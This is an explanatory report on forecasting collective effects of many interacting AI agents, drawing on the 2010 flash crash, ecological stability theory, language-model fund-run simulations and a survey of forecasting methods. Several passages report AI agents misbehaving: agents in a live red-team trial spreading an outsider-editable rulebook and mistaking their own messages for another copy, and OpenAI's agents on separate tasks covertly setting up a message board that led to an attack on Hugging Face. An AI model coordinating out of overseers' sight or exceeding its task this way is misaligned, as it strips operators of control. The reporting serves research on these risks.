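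## The flash crash of 2010 and AI investors: many agents reacting to the same signal

In the flash crash on the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. Automated programs did much of the trading, and the most active of them were following their usual rules. Researchers later obtained a record of every trade in the market where the crash began, so they could compare each type of trader's activity with the changes in price.

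### Half an hour on 6 May

Two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), reconstructed the crash in a joint report. MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reprints an edited summary, which focuses on the E-mini, a futures contract that tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies.

By 2:30 pm in New York, worries about European government debt had pushed the Dow Jones index down about 2.5%. Orders waiting to buy E-minis, which traders call depth, had shrunk from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion. The less depth there is, the further a sale pushes the price.

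At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect the shares it held against further losses. Its program aimed to sell a number of contracts equal to 9% of those traded in the previous minute, whatever the price. It sold all 75,000 in 20 minutes. When the company had made a similar sale before, partly by hand and partly with programs that took price and time into account, the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours.

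High-frequency traders, whose programs trade very often but rarely hold much, probably bought the first batches. They built up about 3,300 contracts, then sold about 2,000 of them between 2:41 and 2:44, while the price fell 3%. Other firms bought the cheaper E-minis and sold the matching shares, which pushed down stock prices too. The fund company's program responded to the heavier trading by selling faster.

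Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded over 27,000 contracts, rapidly buying and reselling among themselves, but added only about 200 to their holdings. Market depth fell to $58 million, less than 1% of its morning level, and the price dropped another 1.7%.

At 2:45:28, a safety system at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Selling pressure eased and more buyers appeared. The price stabilised when trading resumed, and by 3:08 it was nearly back to its level before the drop.

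Individual shares went through a second crisis. Many firms' programs had paused automatically because prices had moved so far, and some firms then stopped trading completely. With few buyers left, over 20,000 trades took place at prices at least 60% above or below their 2:40 levels, some at a cent and others at $100,000. Most prices were normal again by about 3:00, and the exchanges later cancelled the extreme trades.

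At the halt, forecasts based on either the current price or its trend would have failed. If the index had kept falling for ten minutes at the rate of the last 15 seconds before the halt, it would have halved. A forecast that the price would stay the same would have missed a recovery of about 5%. At 2:30 a forecaster could have seen that market depth had more than halved, which made the market vulnerable, but could not have known that a huge sale would begin two minutes later. Trading volume was misleading because heavy trading can look like a plentiful supply of buyers.

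### The dispute over causes

CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, objected to the focus on one sale, pointing out that the 75,000 contracts were 1.3% of the day's trading and less than 9% of trading during the sale. CME Group had an interest in defending its market, and its comparison is misleading because much of the trading was the same contracts changing hands repeatedly.

*The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined more than 15,000 accounts and found that high-frequency traders and slower market makers together never held more than 6,000 contracts. The sale was more than 12 times that size, so most of it had to go to other buyers.

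Still, the sale can't explain the crash by itself. The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45, as the price fell, and the other 40,000 or so in the next six minutes, as the price rose. Other investors were also selling heavily. By 2:45, investors taking longer-term positions had sold 30,000 more contracts than similar investors had bought.

Researchers have also debated the role of high-frequency traders. Kirilenko and colleagues compared second-by-second changes in these traders' holdings with changes in the price, and found the same relationship during the crash as on the three previous days. In a 2014 draft, they had concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but contributed to it by demanding immediate trades ahead of others. The two findings are compatible because a way of trading that does little harm in a deep market can speed up a price fall in a thin one.

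In 2015, US prosecutors charged the British trader Navinder Sarao with placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel, and said these had contributed to the crash. He pleaded guilty the following year, but how much his orders mattered is still disputed. CFTC commissioner Chilton had already concluded in *Crash Cart* (2010) that there was "no one culprit". In the year before the crash, two sales at least as large had caused no comparable crash, which suggests the conditions around the 2010 sale mattered as much as its size.

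### Did an indicator give warning?

In 2011, the economists David Easley, Marcos López de Prado and Maureen O'Hara argued that a measure called VPIN had given warning of the crash. According to Kirilenko and colleagues' summary, they found that it was abnormally high in the hours beforehand. They divided trading into buckets with equal numbers of contracts and estimated how much of the trading in each bucket was started by buyers and how much by sellers. VPIN is the average gap between the two, as a share of the bucket. A bucket of 1,000 contracts with 700 started by buyers and 300 by sellers counts as 0.4. Lopsided trading may mean that some traders know more than others, and market makers that keep losing to these traders may withdraw.

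Torben Andersen and Oleg Bondarenko disputed this in 2014. They found that VPIN peaked after the crash, not before it, and that its apparent ability to predict volatility came mainly from a mechanical link with trading volume. When they later used more detailed records to identify who had started each trade, VPIN moved in the opposite direction. Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had tested a different version of the measure.

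The critics' objection is serious because volume is easy to observe without VPIN, so a warning measure needs to add information that volume doesn't provide. Even if VPIN was unusually high at 2:30, a single crash can't show how often it is high when no crash follows. A signal that appears on only 1% of calm trading days would still give two or three false alarms a year.

### Why testing each program would have missed the effect

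If the fund company had tested its program on records of past trading, selling 9% of the volume would have looked cautious, because the program slows down when trading is light. But the test would have missed how real trading volume reacts to the program's own sales.

A simple model shows the difference. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute for their own reasons, and every contract the program sells leads to *k* contracts of trading, including the original sale. The program's sales in the next minute are then

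next sales = 0.09 × (10,000 + *k* × current sales).

If nobody resells what the program sells, *k* is 1 and sales settle at about 990 contracts a minute. They settle at about 1,640 if *k* is 5, and at 9,000 if *k* is 10. If *k* is above about 11, sales keep growing until the program has nothing left to sell. The program follows the same rule in each case, and only the amount of reselling by other traders differs.

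The high-frequency traders' programs would also have passed if tested separately. Keeping holdings small protects a firm from large losses, and it works well as long as someone else wants to buy. An observer who had studied these traders over the previous three days could have predicted their behaviour on 6 May, but not its effect on the price when few other buyers remained.

The same applies to trading firms' automatic pauses in the stock market. Pausing after an extreme price move is sensible for one firm, because the prices might be wrong. But when many firms use similar limits, they all stop buying at once. In the flash crash, the firms' behaviour was correlated without a shared model or any communication, because they reacted to the same falling prices in similar ways.

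A tester would have had to run the programs together in a market with very few buyers to find these effects. That is hard to arrange when competing firms own the programs and keep them secret.

### How a system can become unstable as it grows

In 1972, the ecologist Robert May asked whether large systems with many connections are more stable than small ones, as many ecologists believed. He imagined *n* members, such as species, at a point of balance. After a small disturbance, each would return to balance at a rate of 1 if left alone. May then let a share *C* of the possible pairs affect each other, with random strengths that averaged zero and had a standard deviation of σ. A large system of this kind almost certainly returns to balance if

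σ√(*nC*) < 1,

and almost certainly doesn't if the value is above 1.

The square root appears because each member is affected by about *nC* others, and these random effects partly cancel, so their combined size grows with the square root of their number. The system stays stable as long as this combined effect is weaker than each member's own tendency to return to balance.

If *C* is 0.1 and σ is 0.3, the value is 0.95 for 100 members and 1.04 for 120, and the threshold is about 111 members. Someone who watched the system grow from 20 to 100 members would have seen it recover from every small disturbance, although more slowly as it grew. A forecast that it would also recover with 120 members would be wrong.

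May's result covers only small disturbances, and it doesn't show whether an unstable system collapses, oscillates or finds a new balance. It also makes the strong assumption that the links are random. In a food web, a predator gains from its prey while the prey loses. In 2012, Stefano Allesina and Si Tang found that such opposite effects make a system much more stable. If the strengths of the links follow a normal distribution, the opposite effects multiply the left side of May's condition by 0.36, which raises the threshold in the example from 111 members to about 840. If the members of each pair instead both gain or both lose, the factor is 1.64 and the threshold falls to about 41.

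Traders that react to the same signal violate another assumption, that effects average zero. When one sale lowers the price and leads others to sell, the effects add up instead of cancelling. If the average effect in the example were 0.15 rather than zero, instability would begin at about 67 members, and the combined effect would grow in proportion to the number of members rather than its square root.

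How strongly a network's members affect each other can also change while their number stays the same. On 6 May, market depth fell by more than 99%, so each sale moved the price much further than it would have that morning. A forecaster who counted only traders or programs would have missed this. Nobody has measured σ for a network of AI agents, so May's condition can't predict when one will become unstable. But it does give a reason to distrust a record of stability from when the network was smaller or its members affected each other less.

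### A run on a fund, with AI investors

Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, a working paper published by the European Central Bank, simulated investors deciding whether to take their money out of a fund. The fund has 50 investors, 30 of whom can leave early and receive 1 each. To pay them, the fund must sell assets at a loss, which falls on those who stay. If *W* investors leave, each of the others receives

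2θ × (50 − 1.25*W*) / (50 − *W*),

where θ measures the strength of the economy on a scale from 0 to 1. At θ = 0.55, an investor who stays earns 1.10 if nobody leaves but only 0.92 if 20 do. Staying pays as long as no more than 13 others leave.

Leaving is always better when θ is below 0.5, and staying is always better when it is above about 0.77. Between those values, everyone staying and everyone leaving are both stable outcomes, because each investor does best by doing what the others do. When the researchers tested a single AI investor whose decision nobody else could affect, it switched from leaving to staying at about 0.5, as theory predicts, but the test did not show what 30 of them would do together.

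The researchers first used Q-learning programs, which learn by trial and error like those in the pricing simulations. All 30 left when θ was below about 0.56 and all stayed when it was higher. The researchers then had the fund pay in full with probability θ and otherwise default, leaving those who stayed with nothing. This didn't change the average payoff, but the programs now left together even when staying was better whatever the others did.

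Anand and colleagues call this the hot stove effect, after Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove will never sit on a cold one either. At θ = 0.8, staying earns 1.05 on average even if all 29 others leave. But each new result moves a program's estimate a tenth of the way towards that result, so one default lowers an estimate of 1.05 to about 0.94. The program then leaves, and learns nothing more about staying until it next stays at random, which happens less often as training goes on. Each program that leaves also lowers the payoff for those that stay.

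The researchers then replaced the programs with 30 copies of DeepSeek's language model R1. Each copy received the same instructions and decided separately, with randomness set to zero. In the middle range, some copies stayed and others left. Their written reasoning showed different expectations about what the others would do, and the instructions gave no reason to prefer one expectation over another. Default risk hardly changed their decisions, because they compared average payoffs.

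Giving the language models different information made their behaviour easier to predict. When each received a slightly inaccurate private estimate of θ, they all reasoned that an investor would leave if its estimate fell below some threshold. The share that left closely matched the theory's prediction.

*Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) contrasts these runs with algorithmic pricing, where learning programs settle on prices that benefit all the sellers. In the runs, the programs learned to coordinate on an outcome that harmed all of them. A forecaster therefore can't tell from a tendency to coordinate whether the result will be good or bad for those involved.

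The experiment used only one language model, which made a single decision from an explicit formula. In a real market, investors' agents could watch others leave and react. They might also develop shared conventions over many decisions, as language models did in the naming game. The evidence about expectations is also indirect, because a second language model extracted them from the first model's reasoning.

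### AI-managed wealth and the effect of adoption

Averaging many investors' decisions removes much of their individual error, but not an error that they share. If the average correlation between the views of any two of *N* investors is ρ, they vary together as much as a smaller number of independent investors would:

effective number = *N* / [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ].

If ρ is 0.5, ten investors count as 1.8 independent investors, and a million count as 2. In *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, Kohli (2026) estimates that the clients of AI advisers count as about 2.0, based on the market shares of consumer chatbots and how similarly their models behave. Even if many providers had equally small shares, the number would rise only to 3.5, because models from different companies also resemble each other.

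This seems to make a crash more likely when investors depend on fewer models. Kohli tested the idea by simulating a market of 20 large US stocks in which AI agents managed part of the wealth. Each agent formed views about the stocks, and many also followed automatic risk rules. Half reduced their holdings when volatility rose too far, and 30% sold half of them after losing 15%. Kohli measured the fall that the agents' own trading caused in the worst 1% of five-day periods.

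This fall grew as agents managed more of the market, from 0.62% at a 1% share to 1.41% at 5% and 2.16% at 15%. Doubling the agents' share made the fall about 38% larger. Ordinary volatility hardly changed, at 19.5% a year without agents and 19.7% with a 15% share, so an observer who tracked only volatility would have concluded that the agents had almost no effect.

The steady growth depends on the assumption that a sale's effect on the price rises with the square root of its size. Kohli also analysed a simpler case in which the effect rises in proportion to size. If each fall triggers sales that lower the price by a fraction κ of that fall, the total fall follows the same formula as for a self-spreading text, with κ in place of R. It is 5 times the original fall when κ is 0.8 and 20 times when κ is 0.95. Because κ is proportional to the agents' share of the market, a 19% rise in adoption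 would be enough to take κ from 0.8 to 0.95 and quadruple the total fall. At κ = 1 the fall would have no limit. A forecaster who has seen only low adoption can't easily tell which assumption is closer to the truth, and the two give very different forecasts.

Dependence on a few models did not increase market-wide falls. When agents held strong views, the fall was 2.05% if those views were independent and 1.44% if all the agents used one provider. Replacing the current mix with ten equal providers changed the result by 0%, with a margin of error of 5 percentage points. Kohli explains that agents' views mostly lead them to move money from one stock to another, while risk rules make them sell all their stocks at once. Giving agents different settings for these rules cut the fall by 52%. Slowing sales and limiting total trading as well brought the reduction to 63%.

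Concentration did matter when one provider's model received false information. Prices fell by up to 1.05% if that provider served 80% of agents, compared with 0.19% if it was one of ten equal providers. Agents that depended on a few models were also more likely to crowd into the same stocks.

Kohli also added the agents to records of past crises. With a 10% share, they deepened the 2020 crash by 8.6 percentage points but made the 2008 crash slightly shallower. In the slower 2008 decline, they sold early and had time to buy again before prices reached their lowest point.

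These results come from one independent researcher's simulation. Its agents follow fixed rules and are not language models, and no trader in it tries to profit from their predictable sales. The size of the fall is also uncertain, since what appears to be the same baseline gives 1.41% in one set of runs and 1.95% in another. The comparison between providers and risk rules is more reliable because it uses the same simulated market histories for each version.

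### When a shared model is not the problem

Counting model providers may be a poor way to measure how similar AI investors are. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) compared the errors of language models in simulated markets. Two highly capable models from different providers had more strongly correlated errors than two weaker models from the same provider. If this also holds in real markets, investors could use more providers and still end up with more similar agents because all the models had improved.

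Using a variety of models doesn't guarantee stable prices either. *Machine Spirits* (2026) tested 15 language models in simulated asset markets and found that mixtures of models could produce highly variable prices without any outside shock. Some agents that were profitable also made prices more volatile.

So knowing whether agents share a model isn't enough to predict whether they will herd. Identical copies of DeepSeek disagreed because their instructions allowed several reasonable expectations. In 2010, different firms' programs stopped buying at about the same time because each had a limit on how far prices could move before it stopped. A forecaster needs to know what makes the agents act, how many of them react to the same change, and whether their actions strengthen it.

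Kohli proposes measuring this from the agents' total trading rather than from their models. The index combines how much their total trades vary with market volatility and the effect of trades on prices. Across 240 simulated economies, it explained 56% of the variation in later market-wide falls, compared with 23% for the agents' share of the market and none for concentration among providers. But Kohli derived the index from the same model that generated the economies, and nobody has yet tested it on real trading by AI agents.

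## Methods of forecasting and how they would have fared in these cases

Kohli's index is one of several methods for forecasting what a network will do. The seven below have at least some track record. The cases test them only roughly, because anyone who knows how a case ended can find a method that seems to predict it. A stricter test is whether someone using the method beforehand would have known what to measure, and whether the measurement would have changed their forecast.

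### Lists of mechanisms drawn up in advance

The simplest method is to write down how agents could affect each other before anyone has seen it happen. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, classify failures by the agents' goals. Agents with the same goal may fail to cooperate (miscoordination), agents with different goals may clash (conflict), and agents may cooperate where people want them to compete (collusion). They also list seven conditions that make such failures more likely. One is network effects, where a small change in the connections between agents can alter the behaviour of the whole group.

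*Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025), a study from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, surveys published examples and presents two detailed scenarios, one about an electricity grid and one about welfare offices. In the welfare scenario, one office's agent wrongly labels a citizen "high risk" and the agents of other offices adopt the label. People who face constant checks then apply for less help, and the system treats the fall in applications as a fall in need. The study identifies 17 risks in seven categories. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* notes that the categories group risks by how agents interact rather than by type of model, which should keep the list useful when models change.

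Moltbook and OpenAI's message board are a fairer test of such lists than petrol prices and the flash crash, because Hammond and colleagues already cite research on algorithmic pricing and the crash. Their list came out almost a year before Moltbook and includes correlated failures among similar agents, cascading security failures, and abilities that agents have only as a group. It also covers conventions, but its overview presents them as a remedy for miscoordination, which would not have prepared a reader for groups that settle on one letter for no good reason. The entry by Darius and colleagues on uncontrollable communication describes something close to what OpenAI's agents did five months later.

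Neither list gives probabilities or dates, so no event can prove it wrong, and a list of 17 risks will probably include something that later happens. The lists are useful for deciding what to measure. A forecaster in January 2026 with correlated failures on a checklist would have had a reason to ask what Moltbook's agents had in common, and could have found the instruction file. The lists would have helped a forecaster identify the mechanism in most of the cases, but not predict the size or timing in any of them.

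### Predicting groups from single agents

A forecaster can also measure agents one at a time and calculate how a group will perform. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tried this with office work, financial analysis, web research, programming, system administration and planning in Minecraft. The study's 2026 revision covers 260 combinations of model, task set and team structure. Teams and single agents had the same tools and total computing budget.

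In an independent team, the agents work separately and a program joins their answers without checking them. In a centralised team, a coordinator assigns work and reviews it. The members of a decentralised team debate with each other, and a hybrid team has both a coordinator and debate between members.

| Structure | Tasks solved | Turns per task | Growth of errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 1.0 |
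| Independent | 37.0% | 11.4 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised | 47.7% | 26.1 | 7.8 |
| Hybrid | 45.2% | 44.3 | 5.1 |
| Centralised | 46.3% | 27.7 | 4.4 |

The last column is easy to misread. It estimates, from records of the runs, how much extra work failures of coordination caused. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) warns that these figures are averages over mixed tasks and not ratios of failure probabilities, for which it derives an upper limit. Suppose each of *n* agents makes an error with probability *p*, independently of the others, and a single unnoticed error spoils the result. The group then fails with probability

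1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*,

which is never more than *n* times *p*. Four agents that each err 10% of the time fail together 34% of the time, or 3.4 times as often as one. No team of four could reach 17.2 on that measure. If we count failed tasks instead, the independent teams failed on 63% and single agents on 53%, a ratio of only 1.2.

The kind of task mattered more than the team structure. A coordinator raised scores by 81% in financial analysis, where agents can research different questions at the same time. In Minecraft, where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team scored 39% to 70% lower than a single agent.

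Kim and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to predict success from the properties of the agent, the task and the team. It explains 37% of the variance in combinations left out of the fitting. The first version, with four task sets instead of six, had explained 51%, so the model did worse once the tasks became more varied. A much simpler version, which uses only the AI model's general capability and the numbers of tools and agents, explains 36%, so measuring how the teams coordinated added very little to the variance explained. The full model is better at ranking team structures, and picked the best of the five for 87% of the combinations left out.

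Kim and colleagues' most reliable finding is that extra agents stop helping once a single agent solves more than about 45% of the tasks. This would have correctly suggested that agents on OpenAI's message board could benefit from working together, since many had tasks they could not solve alone. Other results would have misled a forecaster. Turns per task rose faster than the number of agents, and the researchers conclude that when more than three or four agents share a fixed budget, each has too little left for reasoning. But each of OpenAI's agents had its own budget. The researchers also assigned every team its structure and tested no more than nine agents, so their model can't estimate the chance that hundreds of separate agents will form a team by themselves.

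Single-agent measurements worked much better for forecasting the naming game, where researchers could test a model on every possible memory. They can't test a model this thoroughly for an open forum, because nobody can list every message that might appear there.

### Small live trials

Researchers can instead run a few real agents under realistic conditions and watch what goes wrong. For *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) ran six agents for two weeks on OpenClaw, the program most of Moltbook's agents used. Each agent had an email account, persistent file storage and a chat channel, and shared some of these with other agents. Twenty researchers worked with the agents and tried to make them fail.

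Several failures needed more than one agent. Two agents shared what they knew to fix a file download problem, and this habit also spread a mistake. One agent had adopted a set of rules from a document that an outsider could still edit. Without being asked, it sent the link to a second agent, so the outsider could influence both.

In another case, two agents separately judged that an email claiming to come from their owner was fake. The email said someone had stolen a chat account, and both agents had checked by asking that same account. They were right, but each took the other's agreement as confirmation when it added no independent evidence. A third agent read its own earlier messages in a shared channel, mistook them for messages from a second copy of itself, and began posting its code for comparison.

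Contact between agents helped at least once. An agent that had refused a suspicious request saw that another had complied, and warned it. The two then agreed on a more cautious policy, although nobody had told them to discuss the matter.

Shapira and colleagues argue that such trials are suited to finding unknown problems, because a single example is enough to show that a failure is possible. A trial is much weaker evidence that something won't happen. If an event doesn't occur in *n* independent observations, its true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Six agents over 14 days give at most 84 agent-days, so an event that never appeared could still happen on 3.6% of agent-days, or about 43 times a day among 1,200 agents.

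In *Import AI 447*, Clark concludes from the study that testing has to move from single models to the environment where agents meet, and that standards for such tests are a long way off. The trial would have caught Moltbook's security problems. But its agents rarely acted without detailed instructions, even when their owners told them to act on their own, and their scheduled tasks often failed to run. A forecaster who took this as normal for AI agents would have failed to predict the board that OpenAI's agents began about three months later. The trial's two weeks would also have been far too short for the rise in petrol margins to appear.

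### Simulation with many language-model agents

A simulation can include thousands of agents and repeat the same month many times. Most of these simulations use language models to stand in for people, and researchers often validate the results poorly. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025) reviewed 35 papers, 15 of which relied only on someone's judgement that the results looked believable. In the worst cases, researchers asked a language model whether its own behaviour was believable. *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (2025) describes better practice, such as comparing simulated opinions with large surveys, but still calls validation a central bottleneck. According to *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026), validation methods "remain nascent".

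Even a believable simulation can depend on details that seem unimportant. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by betraying the other but both do better if neither does. They described the same strategic player in a paragraph, a bullet list or a table, and the change of layout alone shifted the cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points. In another model, the same change shifted it by 1 point, so researchers can't assume that a check on one model holds for the next.

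Ye and colleagues recommend stricter checks for bolder claims. If a simulation is only used to suggest an idea, its result should hold when the prompt, random seed or model changes. If it is used to explain why an effect occurs, the result must also hold under changes to the agents' memory, to who meets whom and to how the researchers measure the result. They reserve the strictest standard for simulations meant to guide policy.

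Forecasters of agent networks can run the same models that the network will use, so unlike those who simulate people, they needn't ask whether a language model behaves like a person. The simulation's prompts, tools, memories and tasks still have to match the network's. For a forecast about next year, the right models may not exist yet, so a simulation with today's models extrapolates from the present, even if it includes a million agents. A forecaster can partly correct for this by repeating the simulation with several generations of models and checking whether the result changes steadily.

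The strongest test of a simulation would be to fit it to a network's first weeks and then use it to predict the weeks that followed. De Marzo and colleagues' model of the wiki reproduced the overall pattern of usernames with a single copying rule, but they had fitted the model to the same records.

Simulation would have predicted at least the direction of the pricing effect, and researchers first found the conventions and the runs on a fund in simulations. Outsiders simulating OpenAI's message board in early 2026 would probably have missed what happened there, because they had no access to the research model and no reason to give agents impossible tasks.

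### Early-warning signals

Some systems recover more slowly from small disturbances as they approach a threshold. In *Early-warning signals for critical transitions* (2009), the ecologist Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed using this slowdown to detect an approaching collapse without knowing exactly where the threshold lies. *Early Warning Signals in Phase Space* explains that researchers can observe the slowdown directly by disturbing the system, or infer it from how measurements of the system vary over time.

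A simple model shows how the inference works. Suppose a share *a* of any disturbance is left after one day, and new random disturbances with variance *s*² arrive daily. The correlation between one day's deviation and the next is then *a*, and the variance of the deviations is

*s*² / (1 − *a*²).

If *a* is 0.5, half of a disturbance disappears within a day and the variance is 1.3*s*². If *a* is 0.9, half of a disturbance takes almost a week to disappear and the variance is 5.3*s*², although the disturbances are no larger. If *a* is 1, the system no longer recovers.

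Language models in the opinion game should show the same pattern. When the majority force β is below 1, a small majority fades in a time proportional to 1/(1 − β). Fading takes three times as long at β = 0.9 as at 0.7, and 30 times as long at 0.99 as at 0.7. An operator could create small majorities and measure how long they last.

In many cases there is no useful signal. The signals suit systems in which a slow change weakens the ability to recover from disturbances, but *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* lists at least three other ways to reach a tipping point. An operator who switches a group of agents from one model to another can cross a critical group size in a single step, leaving no gradual approach to observe. A sudden shock can also tip a system that was far from a threshold. Jäger and Füllsack (2019), in *Systematically false positives in early warning signal analysis*,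 add that some classes of systems always show the signals without ever reaching a transition.

The method has a mixed record outside the laboratory. *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data* found it of limited use on data from real lakes. *No evidence of critical slowing down in two endangered Hawaiian honeycreepers*, a study of two bird species, points out that researchers in laboratory tests judge the signals after they know the outcome, while a conservation manager has to judge them beforehand.

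The speed of a transition can also make it hard to forecast. *Rate of forcing and the forecastability of critical transitions* (Clements and Ozgul, 2016) notes that in non-biological systems the strength of the signals depends partly on how fast the transition happens. Fast change also leaves less data. Even with 50 daily measurements before a change and 50 after it, a rise in the correlation from 0.5 to 0.7 is only slightly larger than the expected error in the difference. OpenAI's second board went from its first message to a mass attack in under three days, so daily measurements would have been useless, and hourly measurements would have given only about 60 values.

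Early-warning signals might have caught a slow rise in R, because outbreaks last longer as R approaches 1. They would have missed the fragile convention in the naming game, because its fragility showed only when committed agents were present. This is a good reason to disturb a network deliberately as well as watch it. It is unclear whether early-warning signals would have caught the flash crash, because the dispute over VPIN is unresolved.

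### Expert panels and questions that can be scored

A panel of experts can consider evidence that no formula includes, such as a company's plans. In the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, experts answer separately, then see each other's reasons without names attached and revise their answers. The organiser usually takes the median of the revised answers.

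The question about the mathematics gold medal had a clear answer, so we know that both groups of forecasters expected the medal later than it came. Forecasts of second-order effects rarely have a clear answer. For example, the forecast "AI pricing will hurt drivers" could fit almost any later price.

A better question names a quantity, a threshold, a date and a source. One example is "In 2027, will the average margin at German petrol stations whose local competitors all use pricing software be at least 25% higher than at stations without such software?" This describes the effect well, but nobody could settle it without a record of who uses the software. Another is "Will the average margin at all German stations be at least 10 cents a litre in 2027, calculated from their reported prices?" Anyone with the price data, tax rates and wholesale costs could answer it, but oil prices or a new tax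 could also change the result. A forecaster can ask both questions and press for the data needed to settle the first.

Some questions need a condition, as in "If a company lets at least 10,000 agents write to one shared store, will it suspend them within three months?" If the condition isn't met, the organiser cancels the question. Conditions help with second-order effects because forecasters who disagree about whether a network will exist can still compare their forecasts of its effects.

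The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 20% scores 0.64 if the event happens and 0.04 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25. A single result is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, since events with a 20% chance should happen one time in five. A panel therefore needs many smaller questions about the same effect, including some that can be answered within weeks.

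Panels would probably have predicted Moltbook's security problems, which Karpathy was certain would occur. They would have missed OpenAI's board, because few people would have thought to ask whether agents on separate tasks would organise a project together. Even after the first reports of the attack, Ajeya Cotra pictured something quite different from what she later found. The lists of mechanisms are useful for finding questions to put to a panel, because each entry can become one.

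### Raising the number of agents in stages

The last method starts with few agents, adds more in steps, and stops if a measurement crosses a limit the operator set beforehand. Medical researchers have long used the same approach to find safe doses. In one common design for cancer drugs, three patients receive a low dose. If none has a severe side effect, the next three receive a higher dose. If one does, three more receive the same dose, and if two or more do, the increases stop.

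An operator could scale up in stages, running 10 agents, then 30, 100, 300 and 1,000. With GPT-4o in the opinion game, the loss of full agreement would have appeared at the third stage, when only 100 agents were running. Smaller steps reveal a threshold with fewer agents running, but they take longer and give more chances of a false alarm. If each of five stages independently has a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 23%.

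The operator has to set the limit before a project starts because warnings are easy to explain away once it is under way. OpenAI staff noticed agents using an improvised message board in May and again in June, and the second time they advised that the test did not need to stop. A rule to pause whenever supposedly separate agents exchange messages would have applied both times, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

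Each stage also has to last longer than the effect takes to appear. Weekly stages would have missed the rise in petrol margins. The method does not work where nobody controls the number of agents, as on Moltbook.

Staged growth partly addresses what is now called Collingridge's dilemma, which David Collingridge described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but can't foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are visible, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive.

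His own reply was to rely less on foresight and to prefer decisions whose mistakes show up quickly and are easy to undo. A stage with 100 agents qualifies if the operator can stop the agents, restore the shared memory and carry on without them.

The reply fails when a step only looks reversible. OpenAI erased the first board, but the model in training at the time kept whatever it had learnt from using the board. Agents elsewhere may have copied a text before its owner deletes it. A company that pauses at 100 agents may also lose customers to one that doesn't. Before each increase in the number of agents, an operator should therefore test whether it can return the system to an earlier state, for example by restoring an old copy of the shared memory and checking whether the agents' behaviour also returns to what it was.

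### One forecast, step by step

An invented example shows how a forecaster can combine these methods. A company has 2,000 customer-service agents that write notes for each other in a shared store. Its managers want to know whether a false note could spread through most of the network within six months.

The first step is to identify the mechanism. Here, agents read a note, some copy it into their own notes, and other agents read the copies, which is the process R describes.

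The next item is a quantity with a threshold, in this case R with a threshold of 1. The question to be scored is "Will R, measured with harmless test notes, be above 1 on 30 June?"

The forecaster then estimates the current R by planting such notes. Agents read the notes 2,000 times and copy them 40 times, a rate of 2%. If 15 agents a day read each copy and it stays in use for two days, R is 15 × 0.02 × 2 = 0.6. With only 40 copies, sampling error alone means the true R could be anywhere between about 0.4 and 0.8.

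The projection starts from both the point and the slope. From the current point, R will still be 0.6 in June and false notes will die out. Over the past quarter, however, the number of readers per copy rose by 25%, and so did the time a copy stays in use. Together they raised R by 56%. Two more quarters at that rate give

0.6 × 1.56² ≈ 1.5.

R would pass 1 after about three and a half months. If the growth rate falls by a tenth each quarter, as in a damped trend with φ = 0.9, R would reach about 1.3. At R = 1.5, a little over half of all false notes would each reach more than 1,100 agents.

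The forecaster has to turn these projections into one probability. The slope comes from the company adding agents and extending their memory, which should continue. But the slope is estimated from a single quarter of data, and the managers may react to the forecast. A probability of about 65% that R will be above 1 in June seems reasonable, though a colleague who expects the managers to intervene might say 40%.

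Finally, the forecaster writes down what would change the forecast. Next month's measurement won't help much, because the forecast from the slope is 0.7 and the forecast from the point is 0.6, a gap no larger than the likely error. After three months the forecasts are 0.94 and 0.6, a gap that a test of the same size can usually detect. A result below 0.75 would be a reason to abandon the slope forecast. A change in the settings could matter sooner. If the company decides to keep notes in use for 30 days instead of two, and agents continue to read them at the same rate, R rises to 9 and the forecaster should revise the forecast that day.
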